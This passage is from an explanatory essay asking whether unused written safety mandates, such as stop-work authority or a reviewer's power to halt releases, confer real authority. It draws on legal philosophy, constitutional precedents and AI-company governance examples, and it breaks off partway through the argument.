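# Whether written safety mandates confer real authority in organisations

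## The question, and what a written safety mandate is

A written safety mandate is a document that gives a named role in an organisation a power or a duty concerning safety. The document may be a company charter, an internal policy, a contract or a law, and the role may be anything from a deckhand on a drilling rig to a board committee. Many mandates include a stopping power, which is the power to halt, delay or refuse an activity rather than only advise against it. Some of these powers go unused for years, which makes it hard to tell whether their holders have any authority in practice.

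Suppose a software company's charter contains the sentence "The safety reviewer may halt any release." The company appoints a reviewer, who halts none of its 40 releases over the next few years. A critic and the company agree on these facts, but the critic calls the reviewer a figurehead, while the company answers that the power is in the charter for when someone needs it.

The example is invented, but there is a similar real case in construction. *Stop Work Authority and the Bystander Effect*, an article from the risk and insurance publisher IRMI, describes a construction company's safety manager who credited the company's improved safety figures partly to stop-work authority. Under this policy, any worker may stop a job they think is unsafe. The manager had proposed it about ten years earlier and could not recall a single stoppage since. He was still sure it had set the "tone" at the company,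 though his only evidence was anecdotal.

The question matters in practice because written authority can also shift blame. If every worker could have stopped a job that ended in an accident, an employer can fault the workers for not stopping it. The United Steelworkers guide *Bargaining for Stop Work Authority to Prevent Injuries and Save Lives* (2022) recommends that contracts forbid employers from doing this.

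### What a mandate can permit

The reviewer in the example has a power to halt, so releases go ahead unless the reviewer steps in. With a power to refuse sign-off, nothing goes ahead until its holder agrees. American drug manufacturers must have a quality control unit with this second power, covering ingredients, packaging, labels and finished drugs, under *Responsibilities of quality control unit*, a section of the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations. The difference affects what a record with no halts or rejections means. Forty software releases can go out without the reviewer doing anything, whereas 40 batches of drugs on the market mean that the quality unit has made 40 decisions.

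A power to delay can come close to a power to halt. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* describes a board-level safety committee that can delay a release until safety concerns are addressed, and the wording sets no time limit. A right to request a delay is much weaker, because someone else decides whether to grant the request. An adviser has no power to stop a release. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group, for example, assesses risks and recommends safeguards, but the chief executive or a delegate decides (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*).

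Advisers may still have leverage. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) lists several ways a body without binding powers can put pressure on a company, such as publishing its decisions and threatening to resign. Nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, the maker of Taser weapons, resigned publicly after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them first. This kind of leverage works by making a decision damaging for the company, but the company still makes the decision.

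Some mandates leave it unclear which of these powers they confer. "Oversight", a common word in mandates, can mean anything from receiving reports to blocking a launch. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the voluntary accord six AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 concerns internal controls, audits and board oversight. It is unclear from the word "oversight" alone whether a board committee could hold back a model.

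Other texts are more exact about who holds which powers. Under the refinery regulation published by the California Department of Industrial Relations, any employee, including a contractor's employee, may refuse a task that could reasonably result in death or serious physical harm. Any employee may also recommend shutting down a process unit, but only the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order the shutdown.

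Powers to halt may differ a good deal in what triggers them and who can end the halt. The software reviewer may halt "any release", for any reason. Under the US rule for offshore oil and gas work, also in the eCFR, anyone on the facility may stop work, but only when there is an imminent risk of death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm. Those who receive the instruction must comply immediately, but one designated person in charge decides when work resumes. Under the statute set out in the Norwegian Labour Inspection Authority's *Section 6-3. The safety representative's right to halt dangerous work*, an employees' safety representative may halt work that puts life or health in immediate danger if nothing else can avert the danger. The halt lasts until the state inspectorate, not the employer, decides whether work may continue. A union contract at Chevron Phillips Chemical,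 quoted in the United Steelworkers guide, requires consensus with the affected workers before work resumes.

The charter in the example does not specify whether the chief executive may lift a halt that the reviewer has ordered. If the chief executive may do so an hour later, the reviewer has little more than a right to request a delay.

Mandates also differ in whether they permit or require a person to intervene. Several of the sample policies that IRMI reprints both authorise and oblige workers to stop unsafe work. The software reviewer has no such obligation, so breaks no rule by letting a dangerous release through.

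### Who grants the power, and who can take it back

The simplest mandate is a policy that an executive issues and can usually rewrite just as easily. A board resolution binds the executives below the board, though a later board can pass a different one. Companies do withdraw voluntary commitments. In February 2026 the AI developer Anthropic dropped a written pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports one executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". The pledge was a promise by the company, not a power given to one reviewer, but a company can revise a reviewer's power under its own policy in the same way.

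A contract brings in a second party whose consent the company needs. This is a large part of why the United Steelworkers want stop-work authority in collective agreements and do not accept an employer's policy as a substitute. The union also believes that a contract turns a policy workers may not know about, or may not believe, into a procedure they can start themselves. Under the union's 2021 agreement with Delaware City Refining, a disputed stoppage goes from the supervisor to the department manager and the local union president, who report to the refinery manager. Workers lose no pay during the refusal, even if it turns out there was no hazard.

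As *How to design an AI ethics board* points out, an ethics board outside a company can make its decisions binding by contract, but it cannot force the company to follow them. The worst legal consequence the company faces for ignoring the board is liability for breach of contract. It is very difficult, if not impossible, to make the decisions of a body inside the company legally binding. The software reviewer, as an employee, is probably in this weaker position.

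A company cannot change a statute or regulation. The offshore regulation requires the operator to write procedures that give all personnel the authority to stop work. An operator that deleted this authority from its procedures would face penalties and could lose its right to operate. For AI, the United States so far has only proposals at the federal level. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three, all of which would let a government regulator block dangerous models. None would directly give a company's own reviewer any new power.

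One power can rest on several of these foundations at once. The powers of OpenAI's safety committee rest on a board resolution. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI adds an agreement with the state and provides for a contract between OpenAI's non-profit and its business arm. Neither party can end the memorandum alone, but OpenAI can materially change the committee's authority without the attorney general's consent if it gives him advance notice.

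### Three separate questions

When people ask whether the reviewer's power is real, they may have any of three questions in mind.

Whether the power was validly granted is a question about documents and procedures. It depends on whether the people who adopted the charter had the right to do so and followed the proper steps, and whether anyone has since repealed the sentence that grants the power.

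A stopping power is usable if its holder, here the reviewer, would invoke it when needed. The evidence on this concerns a person in a particular job. The United Steelworkers list reasons why workers hold back, including fear of dismissal, pressure from co-workers, the belief that such decisions belong to management, and the feeling that stopping will make no difference.

A stopping power is effective if it is usable and people would obey an order to stop. Whether they would obey depends on the engineers who would have to stop the release and the executives who might tell them to carry on.

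Commentators on AI companies have drawn similar distinctions. Stokel-Walker separates the legal right to intervene from actually intervening. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Zvi Mowshowitz discussed an early version of OpenAI's safety rules that let the board overrule the chief executive. He asked whether the "overrule button" worked in practice and whether the directors felt able to press it.

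The answers can differ. Suppose the chief executive created the reviewer's role in an email, although the company's rules reserve that decision for the board. The grant of authority is defective, but the engineers may still stop work whenever the reviewer asks. Even if the grant is valid, the reviewer may be too worried about losing the job to halt anything, or may order a halt that the release team treats as one more opinion. Something like this last case happened to OpenAI's board in November 2023, when the directors removed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Four days later, after a staff revolt and pressure from investors, he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

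### The argument from non-use

The critic's case against the reviewer can be stated as an argument with three premises. In this argument, "real authority" has its everyday meaning of actual control over what happens.

1. The reviewer has real authority only if the reviewer would order a halt when a release warranted one, and the staff would obey.
2. If the reviewer would do so and the staff would obey, a long run of risky releases would contain some orders to halt.
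3. The company has made a long run of risky releases, 40 of them, and there have been no orders to halt.

Therefore the reviewer has no real authority.

The argument is valid, which means that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Suppose the premises are true and the reviewer has real authority. By premise 1, the reviewer would order warranted halts and the staff would obey. By premise 2, there would then be at least one order to halt among the 40 releases. But by premise 3 there were none, so if the premises are true, the reviewer does not have real authority. In symbols, with A for real authority, E for effective power and H for at least one order to halt, the premises are "if A then E", "if E then H" and "not H", and "not A" follows.

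The company must therefore reject at least one of the three premises if it still insists that the reviewer has real authority. It might instead weaken premise 2 to say that a long run of risky releases would probably contain an order to halt. The record would then be evidence against the reviewer's authority, not proof, and the strength of that evidence would be a further question.

The argument also doesn't show which part of effective power might be missing. Effective power requires a reviewer who would give the order and staff who would obey it. Forty releases without an order give direct reason to doubt the reviewer's willingness, but they don't show whether staff would obey. The reviewer's willingness is still connected to the staff's obedience, since a reviewer who expects staff to ignore an order has little reason to give one.

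Premise 3 is about the record, so a better record could overturn it. Outsiders may not know of halts that took place. The law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that companies need not disclose very much about how they govern themselves. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that follows OpenAI's restructuring, it became known only through testimony in a lawsuit that the company's safety committee had twice formally requested a delay of models. That committee is therefore not an example of an unused power. Internal files can have gaps too. The California refinery rule requires employers to document shutdowns and recommendations to shut down, but its list of required records does not include a worker's refusal to perform a task. Premise 3 would also fail if most of the 40 releases were trivial, since it describes them as risky.

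The company could dispute premise 2 by trying to show that an effective reviewer would have left the same record. Perhaps each release carried some risk, but not enough to justify a halt. Perhaps the engineers removed dangerous features in advance because they expected the reviewer to object, which is roughly what the construction manager believed about his "tone". Or the reviewer may have asked for one more test, which delayed the release by three weeks without a formal order. Drafts, test results and release dates could support these explanations. A release that the reviewer thought unsafe at the time but let through anyway would support the critic.

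Unlike the other premises, Premise 1 could not be settled by any file from the company, because it is a claim about what authority is. A clear case of someone who has authority but would not use it, or whom others would not obey, would be evidence against it. The Norwegian safety representative may be such a case. A representative who is too timid ever to halt work still has the statutory right to do so. If a bolder one halted the work and the employer carried on regardless, it would be natural to say that the employer defied the representative's authority, which implies that the authority existed. The critic can reply that this is authority in law only, and that the dispute was about control over what happens.

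## Whether writing a power down creates it

The company's simplest reply to the critic is that the reviewer has the authority to halt releases because the board adopted the charter properly and nobody has repealed the sentence about halting them. If this is right, premise 1 is false, because a person could have real authority even if they were unwilling to use it or the people around them would ignore it. Much of legal theory supports the company's reply, but with conditions.

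### What kind of right the reviewer has

In a 1913 *Yale Law Journal* article, the American jurist Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld complained that lawyers used the word "right" for several different relations between people. Four of the relations he distinguished apply to the reviewer.

A person has a claim when somebody else owes them a duty, as an employer owes a worker wages. A liberty, which Hohfeld called a privilege, is the absence of a duty. Someone at liberty to walk across a field wrongs nobody by doing so. A power is the ability to change people's duties, claims and liberties by one's own act. Someone who sells their car ends their own claims over it and creates the buyer's. An immunity is protection against another person's power. If a landlord cannot raise the rent before the lease ends, the tenant has an immunity until then.

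| Relation | What it would mean for the reviewer | Does the charter sentence grant it? |
|---|---|---|
| Power | An order to halt puts the engineers under a duty not to release | Yes |
| Liberty | Ordering a halt breaks no duty that the reviewer owes the company | Probably, since "may" normally implies permission |
| Claim | The company owes the reviewer something, such as time to study each release or protection from punishment | No |
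| Immunity | Nobody at the company can take the power away | No |

The engineers are free to release the software until the reviewer orders a halt. The reviewer's right is a power because exercising it changes what the engineers are permitted to do, and this does not depend on how brave the reviewer is. Hohfeld was writing about relations that courts enforce, but his distinctions also fit the rules of a club or a company.

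A person can have a power without being at liberty to use it. Suppose that only the board can amend the charter, and the chief executive tells the reviewer to halt nothing before the end of the quarter. The instruction may take away the reviewer's liberty to order a halt, but not the power to do so. A reviewer who halted a release anyway would be disobeying the chief executive, but the engineers would still have a duty to stop. Similarly, a sales manager whose employer forbids large contracts may still bind the employer by signing one, if the customer had no way of knowing about the limit.

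The missing immunity is a more serious weakness, because the board could repeal the sentence the morning after the reviewer's first halt. A Norwegian safety representative, whose power is statutory, has an immunity against the employer. OpenAI's safety committee has none, although California's attorney general has a claim to notice before the company changes the committee's authority.

A power that someone else can revoke is still a power until they revoke it, so the company's reply is still correct. But a reviewer who expects the board to revoke the power has a reason never to use it.

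### Validity and obedience

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the company's position its best-known theoretical basis in *The Concept of Law* (1961). He argued that many laws do not order anyone to do anything, contrary to the view that laws are essentially orders backed by threats. The rules on wills, contracts and marriage set out what people must do to achieve a certain legal result. Someone who signs a will in front of too few witnesses commits no offence, but the will is void. Hart called these power-conferring rules, and he included among them the rules that let legislatures legislate and judges decide cases.

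This affects how to interpret an unused power. If nobody obeys a rule that imposes a duty, there will be a record of breaches, but a power can go unused without any breach. People who die without a will have not disobeyed the law of wills, and their deaths do not suggest that the law has stopped working. Likewise, the reviewer who let 40 releases through without a halt left an option unused each time. Under the policies reprinted by IRMI that oblige workers to stop unsafe work, however, a worker who sees a danger and carries on has broken the rule, and many such cases would be evidence that the rule is ineffective.

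Hart also distinguished whether a rule is valid from whether people follow it. A speed limit that most drivers exceed is still valid. A rule is valid if it passes the tests by which the system identifies its rules, and Hart called the most basic of these tests the rule of recognition. In Britain, its core is that whatever Parliament enacts is law. At the software company, the test might be whether the board adopted the rule at a properly called meeting and has not since rescinded it, which is true of the sentence about the reviewer.

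Hart still thought that obedience mattered. The rule of recognition exists only because officials use it in practice, and no higher rule makes it valid. He argued that a legal system exists only if people generally obey its valid rules and its officials accept its basic rules as shared standards for their own conduct. One rule can therefore stay valid while people ignore it, provided the system as a whole still meets these conditions.

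The same condition applies to a company. The sentence about the reviewer would remain valid even if the engineers ignored the reviewer, as long as the directors, executives and company lawyers generally treated the charter as a source of binding rules. But in some companies the founder decides everything and nobody consults the charter. People there treat something as a rule only if the founder said it, so the sentence may not count as a rule even if the board adopted it properly.

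### Searle's account

Hart's theory explains when a rule is valid. In *Social Ontology* (2006), the American philosopher John Searle asked what kind of thing an office or a right is, and his answer gives recognition a larger role than Hart's theory does.

Searle begins with a village that builds a wall around its dwellings, which keeps people out because it is hard to climb. Over time the wall decays into a line of stones that anyone could step over, but people still treat it as a boundary and do not cross. The stones now keep people out only because people accept that they have the status of a boundary. Searle calls this a status function, a role that a person or thing can perform only because people collectively recognise it as having that role. Money is his favourite example, and he also uses company officers.

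The rule behind a status function has the general form "X counts as Y in context C". A particular piece of paper (X) counts as a twenty-dollar bill (Y) in the United States (C). At the software company, the person the board appoints counts as the safety reviewer. These rules can be stacked. Typing certain words in an email counts as sending a message, sending that message counts as ordering a halt if the sender is the reviewer, and the order counts as withdrawing permission for the release.

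In *Human Social Reality and Language*, Searle traces status functions to a type of speech act called a declaration, which makes something true by representing it as true. When the chair says "The meeting is adjourned", the meeting is adjourned. A board that adopts the sentence "The safety reviewer may halt any release" is also making a declaration, rather than describing a power the reviewer already had or simply giving an order.

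The declaration need not be written, or even explicit. In one of Searle's examples, members of a group say they had better not decide anything until they have consulted Sally. By treating Sally as the boss, they give her that status, though no rule made her the boss beforehand. Writing a power down is therefore only one way to create it.

When people accept a status, they accept the rights, duties, permissions and other entitlements that come with it, which Searle calls deontic powers. He gives their basic form as "We accept (S has power (S does A))". Here S is the reviewer and A is halting a release. Deontic powers give people reasons to act that do not depend on what they want. An engineer who recognises the reviewer's authority has a reason to stop the release even if the engineer thinks it is safe and does not want to stop it.

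In *Making the Social World* (2010), Searle treats power as a capacity, which a person can have without exercising it. His standard example of a positive deontic power is the American president's veto, which a president still has after four years of vetoing nothing. A deontic power can also exist while no one is thinking about it. Searle points out that the obligation created by a promise continues while everyone involved is asleep. On this account, the reviewer does not lose the power to order a halt merely by not using it.

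The reviewer could still lose the power if people stopped recognising it. Searle holds that status functions last only as long as people keep representing them, although this can be as slight as introducing someone by their title. He cites the Russian revolutionaries, who wanted everyone to say "comrade" because the old forms of address kept the old statuses going. If the software company wrote the reviewer into its charter but left the role out of the release checklist, the staff directory and the training for new engineers, the charter would still grant the power, but the company would not be doing the ordinary things that maintain a status.

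Searle thinks status functions tend to work best when people take them for granted. If nobody at the company ever mentions the reviewer's power, perhaps everyone assumes it, or perhaps everyone has forgotten it, and the release records would look the same in either case. One could find out more by asking the engineers, separately and without warning, what they would do if the reviewer objected to a release an hour before launch.

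Without recognition, Searle writes, "your power is not worth a damn." This could mean that an unrecognised power exists but is useless, or that it does not exist. His general theory suggests the second reading, since he holds that status functions exist only because people accept them. *Restructuring Searle's Making the Social World* raises the objection that people have human rights even when nobody recognises them. Frank Hindriks and Francesco Guala have a separate dispute with Searle over whether rules of the form "X counts as Y" amount to more than ordinary rules about how to behave.

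### Whose recognition counts

Searle's formula begins with "We accept", and in a company it is not obvious who "we" are. The chief executive, the engineers and the reviewer might all disagree about whether the reviewer can halt a release.

The reviewer's own opinion about whether they have the power is the easiest consideration to set aside. People can own a house they don't know they have inherited, and a reviewer who has never read the charter may likewise have the power to halt releases. The reviewer can't use that power until someone mentions it, which is one of the United Steelworkers' complaints about policies that employers write by themselves.

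Disagreement between the executives and the staff has larger consequences. If the engineers would obey the reviewer but the chief executive regards the role as decorative, the reviewer's halts will hold until the chief executive hears of one and tells the engineers to carry on. A written charter at least gives the engineers a way to decide which instruction prevails. If the chief executive takes the role seriously but the engineers do not, a release may go out despite a halt. The reviewer's authority then depends on the chief executive's willingness to reprimand the engineers and, if the software allows it, reverse the release.

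Searle offers a partial answer. People recognise institutions in general, and particular cases usually get their status as instances of the institution. A shopkeeper accepts a banknote without forming a view about that particular note. Similarly, employees who accept that the board makes rules through the charter have, in a sense, accepted every role in it, including roles they have never heard of. This makes recognition very easy to obtain, perhaps too easy. An engineer may sincerely accept the charter and still be astonished to learn that it lets a reviewer cancel a launch. The critic doubts that the engineer's general acceptance would then extend to a reviewer's order to cancel.

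Hart's theory gives a firmer answer. On his account, officials' acceptance determines which rules are valid, while everyone else need only obey most of the time. In a company, the closest equivalents to officials are the people who would settle a dispute about a halt: the board, anyone it has delegated the matter to, and sometimes an outside court or arbitrator. If they would uphold the reviewer, the power is valid even if the release team does not take it seriously, though the team's attitude does affect whether the power is effective.

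Conversely, the people nearby may recognise a status that has no document behind it. Searle takes an example from the economist Hernando de Soto. Many people in poorer countries live on land that their neighbours regard as theirs, but without title deeds a bank does not treat them as owners, so they cannot borrow against it. A reviewer whose authority rests only on the respect of one team is in a similar position. That authority may work well until a new chief executive or a company that buys the business asks where it comes from. Writing the power down gives people from outside the team a way to check it.

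### Whether a valid power lasts until someone repeals it

The company assumes the sentence is still in force because nobody has repealed it. Some legal systems reject this assumption and recognise desuetude, the lapse of a rule through long disuse.

Hart saw no necessary connection between the validity of a particular rule and people's obedience to it, unless the legal system's rule of recognition provides that long-ineffective rules no longer count. Only some systems have such a provision.

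Scottish and English law differ on whether a statute can lapse through disuse, known as desuetude. Scottish courts can hold that an act of the old Scottish Parliament, which sat until 1707, has lapsed, although they look for a contrary practice as well as disuse. English law has no such doctrine for statutes, and its courts have also upheld very old customary rights. In 1818 Abraham Thornton, facing a private prosecution for murder, claimed the medieval right to settle the matter by combat with his accuser. The court agreed that he still had the right. The accuser declined to fight, Thornton went free, and Parliament abolished trial by battle the next year.

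Unlike Hart, the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen held in his *Pure Theory of Law* that a legal norm must have a minimum of effectiveness to be valid. A new statute is valid before anyone has had the chance to obey it, and it stays valid even if some people break it. But if nobody obeys it and no official applies it over a long period, it ceases to be valid. Kelsen described this loss of validity, known as desuetude, as a kind of negative custom, since a settled practice of ignoring a rule can abolish it just as a practice can create one.

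Kelsen's theory supports the critic less than it might seem to, because his test is easier to apply to duties than to powers. The charter sentence implies a conditional rule that the engineers must stop if the reviewer orders a halt. The reviewer has never ordered one, so the engineers have never had occasion to obey or disobey. The forty releases with no halts therefore leave open whether the rule has lapsed through desuetude, though forty ignored halts would make a strong case on Kelsen's theory that it had.

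### Three unused constitutional powers

Constitutions contain some very old unused powers, and their histories give a better idea of when disuse matters.

In 1708 Queen Anne refused her assent to a bill for arming a militia in Scotland. No British monarch has refused assent to a bill since. Parliament never abolished the power, and a bill still needs royal assent to become an act. But by constitutional convention, the monarch now assents to bills that Parliament has passed. Vermeule's *Conventions in Court* describes such a convention as an "unwritten but obligatory" custom or norm. British courts acknowledge conventions but do not enforce them.

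In Hohfeld's terms, the monarch arguably still has the power to refuse assent, since a bill without it would not be law, but has a duty under the convention not to refuse. Even so, in 2019 a few legal scholars argued that ministers could advise the Queen to withhold assent from a Brexit bill that Parliament was passing against the government's wishes, though the government did not try this.

Canada's case is more disputed. Under the Constitution Act of 1867, the federal government can annul a provincial law within a year of receiving a copy of it, a power called disallowance. Dalwood (2024), in *Original Powers*, puts total uses at 121, although the counts by period that she also cites add up to 112. In 1938 the Supreme Court of Canada advised that the power still existed and had no formal limits beyond the procedure. The federal government last used it in 1943, against an Alberta law about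 leasing land to enemy aliens and Hutterites, a religious minority.

Most scholars now think the power is obsolete. The constitutional lawyer Peter Hogg, whom Dalwood quotes, thought that judicial review and democratic responsibility had left no room for it, because courts can deal with provincial laws that violate rights and the province's voters can deal with laws that are merely unwise. The legal scholar Richard Albert makes the most developed argument. His *Los métodos de la reforma informal* (2019) defines constitutional desuetude as the process by which a written rule stops being binding through conscious, sustained disuse and public repudiation by earlier political actors. The text stays in the constitution, but politicians no longer regard the rule as available.

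Albert's test requires a long time, conscious disuse and public repudiation. Dalwood argues that disallowance does not meet the last requirement, because politicians discussed abolishing the power and then left it in place. In 1971 the federal government was willing to give it up as part of a package of reforms, but Quebec rejected the package. Ten years later the provinces insisted on a "notwithstanding clause", which allows legislatures to override certain constitutional rights for up to five years at a time, and this time the federal government kept disallowance.

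She also objects to desuetude more generally, because a neglected provision lets later generations criticise current practice by appealing to the text, and they would lose this if provisions lapsed through disuse. Some people have appealed to disallowance in this way. Baldwin's *B.C. resident starts petition to enact Federal Disallowance Power* describes a petition asking the government to use the power against laws affecting transgender people. In November 2026, after the Supreme Court upheld most of a Quebec law that bans religious symbols for teachers and some other officials, the head of the National Council of Canadian Muslims urged the federal government to consider using disallowance. The leader of the Bloc Québécois rejected the idea, saying that "at some point, the madness has to stop", according to Inquisitr's *Canada's Supreme Court upholds most of Quebec's Bill 21*.

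Dalwood's history shows that the power was kept on paper deliberately, but not that a government could use it today. The federal government has not used it for more than 80 years, even though provinces passed plenty of laws it disliked in that time. If it did disallow a law, the 1938 opinion would help it in court, but no one can know whether the province would comply.

In 1975 Australia's governor-general, the monarch's representative, used a dormant power to dismiss the prime minister. Under the constitution, ministers hold office "during the pleasure of the Governor-General". No governor-general had dismissed a prime minister since the colonies federated in 1901, and many people believed that a governor-general could act only on the prime minister's advice. That October the opposition used its strength in the Senate to delay the bills that funded the government, and the prime minister,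 Gough Whitlam, refused to call a general election. On 11 November the governor-general, Sir John Kerr, dismissed him and appointed the opposition leader, Malcolm Fraser, as caretaker.

People obeyed Kerr's decision to dismiss Whitlam. The Senate passed the funding bills that afternoon. The House of Representatives voted no confidence in Fraser, but Kerr dissolved both houses anyway. The civil service took instructions from Fraser. Whitlam was furious, but he fought the election instead of trying to stay in office. When the Speaker of the House asked the Queen to restore Whitlam, her private secretary replied that the constitution gave the power to the governor-general. Fraser won the December election by a large margin.

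In October 1975 the governor-general still had the authority to dismiss a prime minister, despite 74 years of disuse. The disuse was weak evidence against it, since federal politics had produced few crises of this kind. Kerr held this power without immunity from dismissal himself. He gave Whitlam no warning, and later explained that he feared Whitlam would ask the Queen to dismiss him first. The software reviewer, whom the chief executive can probably dismiss, might have the same reason to act without consulting anyone.

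### Dormant and dead powers

How long each power went unused explains little of the difference between these cases. The Australian power had gone unused for 74 years when Kerr used it, and Canada's for only 28 when the federal government offered to abolish it.

Whether people have repudiated a power is a better guide to whether it is real. British politicians have long treated the monarch's assent as automatic, and almost everyone would see a refusal as a breach of the constitution. Australians disagreed about whether the governor-general could dismiss a prime minister, but enough people in important positions thought he could. It also matters whether something else now does what the power was for. Canadian courts now strike down many of the provincial laws that a federal government might once have disallowed. Australia had no other agreed way to end a deadlock when a prime minister without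 funding refused to call an election.

A power can also be rarely used by design. When Kavanagh (2020) examined Canada's notwithstanding clause in *Underuse of the Override*, it had produced only 18 successful overrides in almost four decades, 15 of them in Quebec, and the federal parliament had never used it. Albert, in *Advisory Review*, had placed the clause "between illegitimacy and desuetude". Kavanagh argued that its designers had meant it to be politically difficult to use so that legislatures would keep it for exceptional cases, and she saw its rare use as a possible success.

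Governments have since used the notwithstanding clause much more often. CityNews' *Supreme Court of Canada upholds most of Quebec's secularism law* (2026) reports that Saskatchewan, Alberta and Ontario have all invoked it since 2019. The November 2026 ruling largely upheld Quebec's use of it. In the Government of Alberta's *Supreme Court upholds notwithstanding clause* (2026), the province's justice minister welcomed the decision and called the clause "a legitimate constitutional tool", publicly defending the power rather than repudiating it.

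A power can also survive in practice after a court has declared it invalid. The American Congress used to write laws that let it cancel some executive decisions by its own vote, without the president's signature. The Supreme Court struck down this "legislative veto" in 1983. Yet according to *Dead Letter, Live Practice* (2025), an article from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, it "never really disappeared". Disallowance is the opposite case, a valid power that nobody uses.

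American scholars disagree about whether practice like this can change the law. Issacharoff and Morrison, in *Constitution by Convention*, defend settled practice as a legitimate source of constitutional meaning. Saikrishna Prakash replied in *Against Constitution by Convention* that this would reward politicians for taking powers that nobody had given them. The same worry applies to disuse. If a power lapsed when it went unused, an executive could undo the board's decision to give it to the reviewer just by discouraging its use for long enough.

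These cases suggest that 40 releases without a halt are not enough to make the reviewer's power dead. Something more would have to happen. For example, the chief executive might announce at a staff meeting that the company does not halt releases, the reviewer might not object, and the board might hear about it and let it stand. Or a new launch committee might take over the reviewer's decisions. After several years of this, it would be reasonable to call the power dead, even if the sentence were still in the charter.

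### How far a company policy resembles law

Some safety mandates, such as the American offshore rule, are law, and an operator cannot end them by ignoring them or by announcing that nobody uses them. An internal policy like the reviewer's differs from law in some ways that help the company's case and others that hurt it.

The software company's sentence is much easier to repeal than a constitutional clause. Obsolete clauses remain in constitutions partly because amending a constitution is so hard, so their survival is little evidence that anyone wants them. The company's board could delete the sentence at its next meeting, so the fact that it hasn't is some evidence that the directors still want the reviewer to have the power. This evidence is weak, because they may have forgotten the sentence, or may keep it because customers and regulators like to see it.

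A company also lacks independent officials, such as the judges who can decide between a province and the federal government when they disagree about disallowance. If the reviewer and the chief executive disagree about a halt, the decision may fall to the chief executive, or to a board that relies on the chief executive for most of its information. A contract can reduce this problem by sending disputes to an outside arbitrator.

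Workplace rules can lose force through disuse, much as laws can under the doctrine of desuetude. American labour arbitrators commonly refuse to uphold the punishment of a worker under a rule that the employer has ignored for years. They usually let the employer revive the rule by first giving clear notice. A board that wanted to remove doubts about the reviewer's power could similarly tell staff that the power still stands and that it expects them to obey a halt.

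The company can therefore rightly say that the reviewer has a valid power, unless the staff and directors have abandoned the charter or openly repudiated the role. This defeats premise 1 if "authority" means a right to give orders that others have a duty to follow. But the critic defined real authority as actual control over what happens, which a valid grant affects but does not guarantee. An engineer who is ordered to halt can look up whether the reviewer has the right to give that order, and some engineers will stop because of what they find.

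## Whether a power exists if nobody would act on it

Suppose every engineer at the software company would ignore an order from the reviewer, and the reviewer knows it. The sentence in the charter could still be valid under Hart's theory. The critic would call this a power in name only, and many economists and some philosophers would agree. They hold that an institution consists of rules people have reason to follow, given what they expect everyone else to do.

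### Rules in equilibrium

*Institutions, Rules, and Equilibria* (Hindriks and Guala, 2014) starts from the idea that institutions are just rules. The economist Douglass North held this view and called institutions "the rules of the game" in a society. The weakness of this view is that some rules have no effect. In 2010 a group of French politicians proposed repealing a 1799 law that forbade women to wear trousers, which nobody had tried to enforce for a long time. People had forgotten that law, but a rule can also fail when everyone knows about it. On many American highways with a 65 mph limit, much of the traffic moves at between 65 and 75.

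Hindriks and Guala use incentives to explain why drivers exceed a highway's limit of 65. It would be pointless for the police to chase someone driving at 67. If they fine nobody below 70, some drivers close to 75 and everybody above it, drivers do best to stay under 75 and the police do best to leave them alone. This is an equilibrium, a pattern in which nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour. Hindriks and Guala acknowledge that the codified limit is still 65, but the effective limit is about 75.

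Hindriks and Guala also reject the view that institutions are simply equilibria and that the rules are unnecessary. Their counterexample is the speckled wood butterfly. A male occupies a patch of sunlight on the forest floor and waits for females. If a second male flies in, the two fight briefly and the intruder nearly always leaves. This pattern is an equilibrium, but it would be odd to say that the first butterfly owns the patch. Butterflies can only follow the pattern they have evolved, whereas people can invent a new one, put it into words and teach it to a newcomer. Hindriks and Guala therefore define institutions as rules in equilibrium, meaning that people can state the rule and each of them has reason to follow it as long as the others do.

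The software company's charter contains a rule about halts, but writing the rule down doesn't by itself give the engineers reason to follow it. If they have none, the rule is like the French law against women wearing trousers, which stayed on the books long after it stopped being enforced. A rule that each person has reason to follow as long as others do doesn't need a document, as with Sally's authority in Searle's example.

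The equilibria that Hindriks and Guala have in mind depend on a shared signal. In a companion article, *A Unified Social Ontology*, they tell an invented story about two herding peoples, whom they call the Nuer and the Dinka. A river separates their pastures until it dries up, and then either people can graze cattle on any piece of land. If both graze the same land, they fight and each gets a payoff of 0. If only one grazes there, it gets 2 and the other gets 1. If both keep away, each gets 1.

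Each side would like to be the one that grazes, but the payoffs don't determine which one does. If each side privately tosses its own coin to decide, they avoid both fights and wasted land only half the time, and each gets 1 on average, the same as it would get by never grazing. Somebody could instead toss a single coin in public and announce who may graze. Each side then does best to follow the announcement if it expects the other to follow it, and the average payoff rises to 1.5. This is a correlated equilibrium, in which each player's choice depends on a signal they all observe and nobody gains by ignoring it while the others follow it.

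The old river bed can coordinate people's behaviour as a coin toss can. The Nuer graze their cattle to the north of it and the Dinka to the south, although either group could easily cross. An outside observer would describe a regularity in where the cattle graze, while a herder would describe a rule about where to take them. Guala and Hindriks argue that these are two descriptions of one arrangement.

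An order to halt can work in the same way. It gives all the engineers the same signal at the same time, and each may have reason to stop because the others will, even though the order, like a red traffic light, doesn't physically stop anyone.

### Where the reviewer's title comes from

This account looks very different from Searle's, with its rules of the form "X counts as Y in context C". Hindriks and Guala argue that his rules are ordinary rules of conduct with a new word added. They start with a simple rule about land:

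- If you are the first to occupy a piece of land, you have the right to its exclusive use.

They then introduce the word "property" and split the rule in two:

- If you are the first to occupy a piece of land, it is your property.
- If a piece of land is your property, you have the right to its exclusive use.

The first half gives the conditions for having a status, and the second half gives its consequences. Together they amount to a rule that first occupation counts as ownership. Deleting the word "property" and joining the halves restores the original rule. People who followed the original rule would behave exactly like people who followed the two halves, so the new word adds only convenience.

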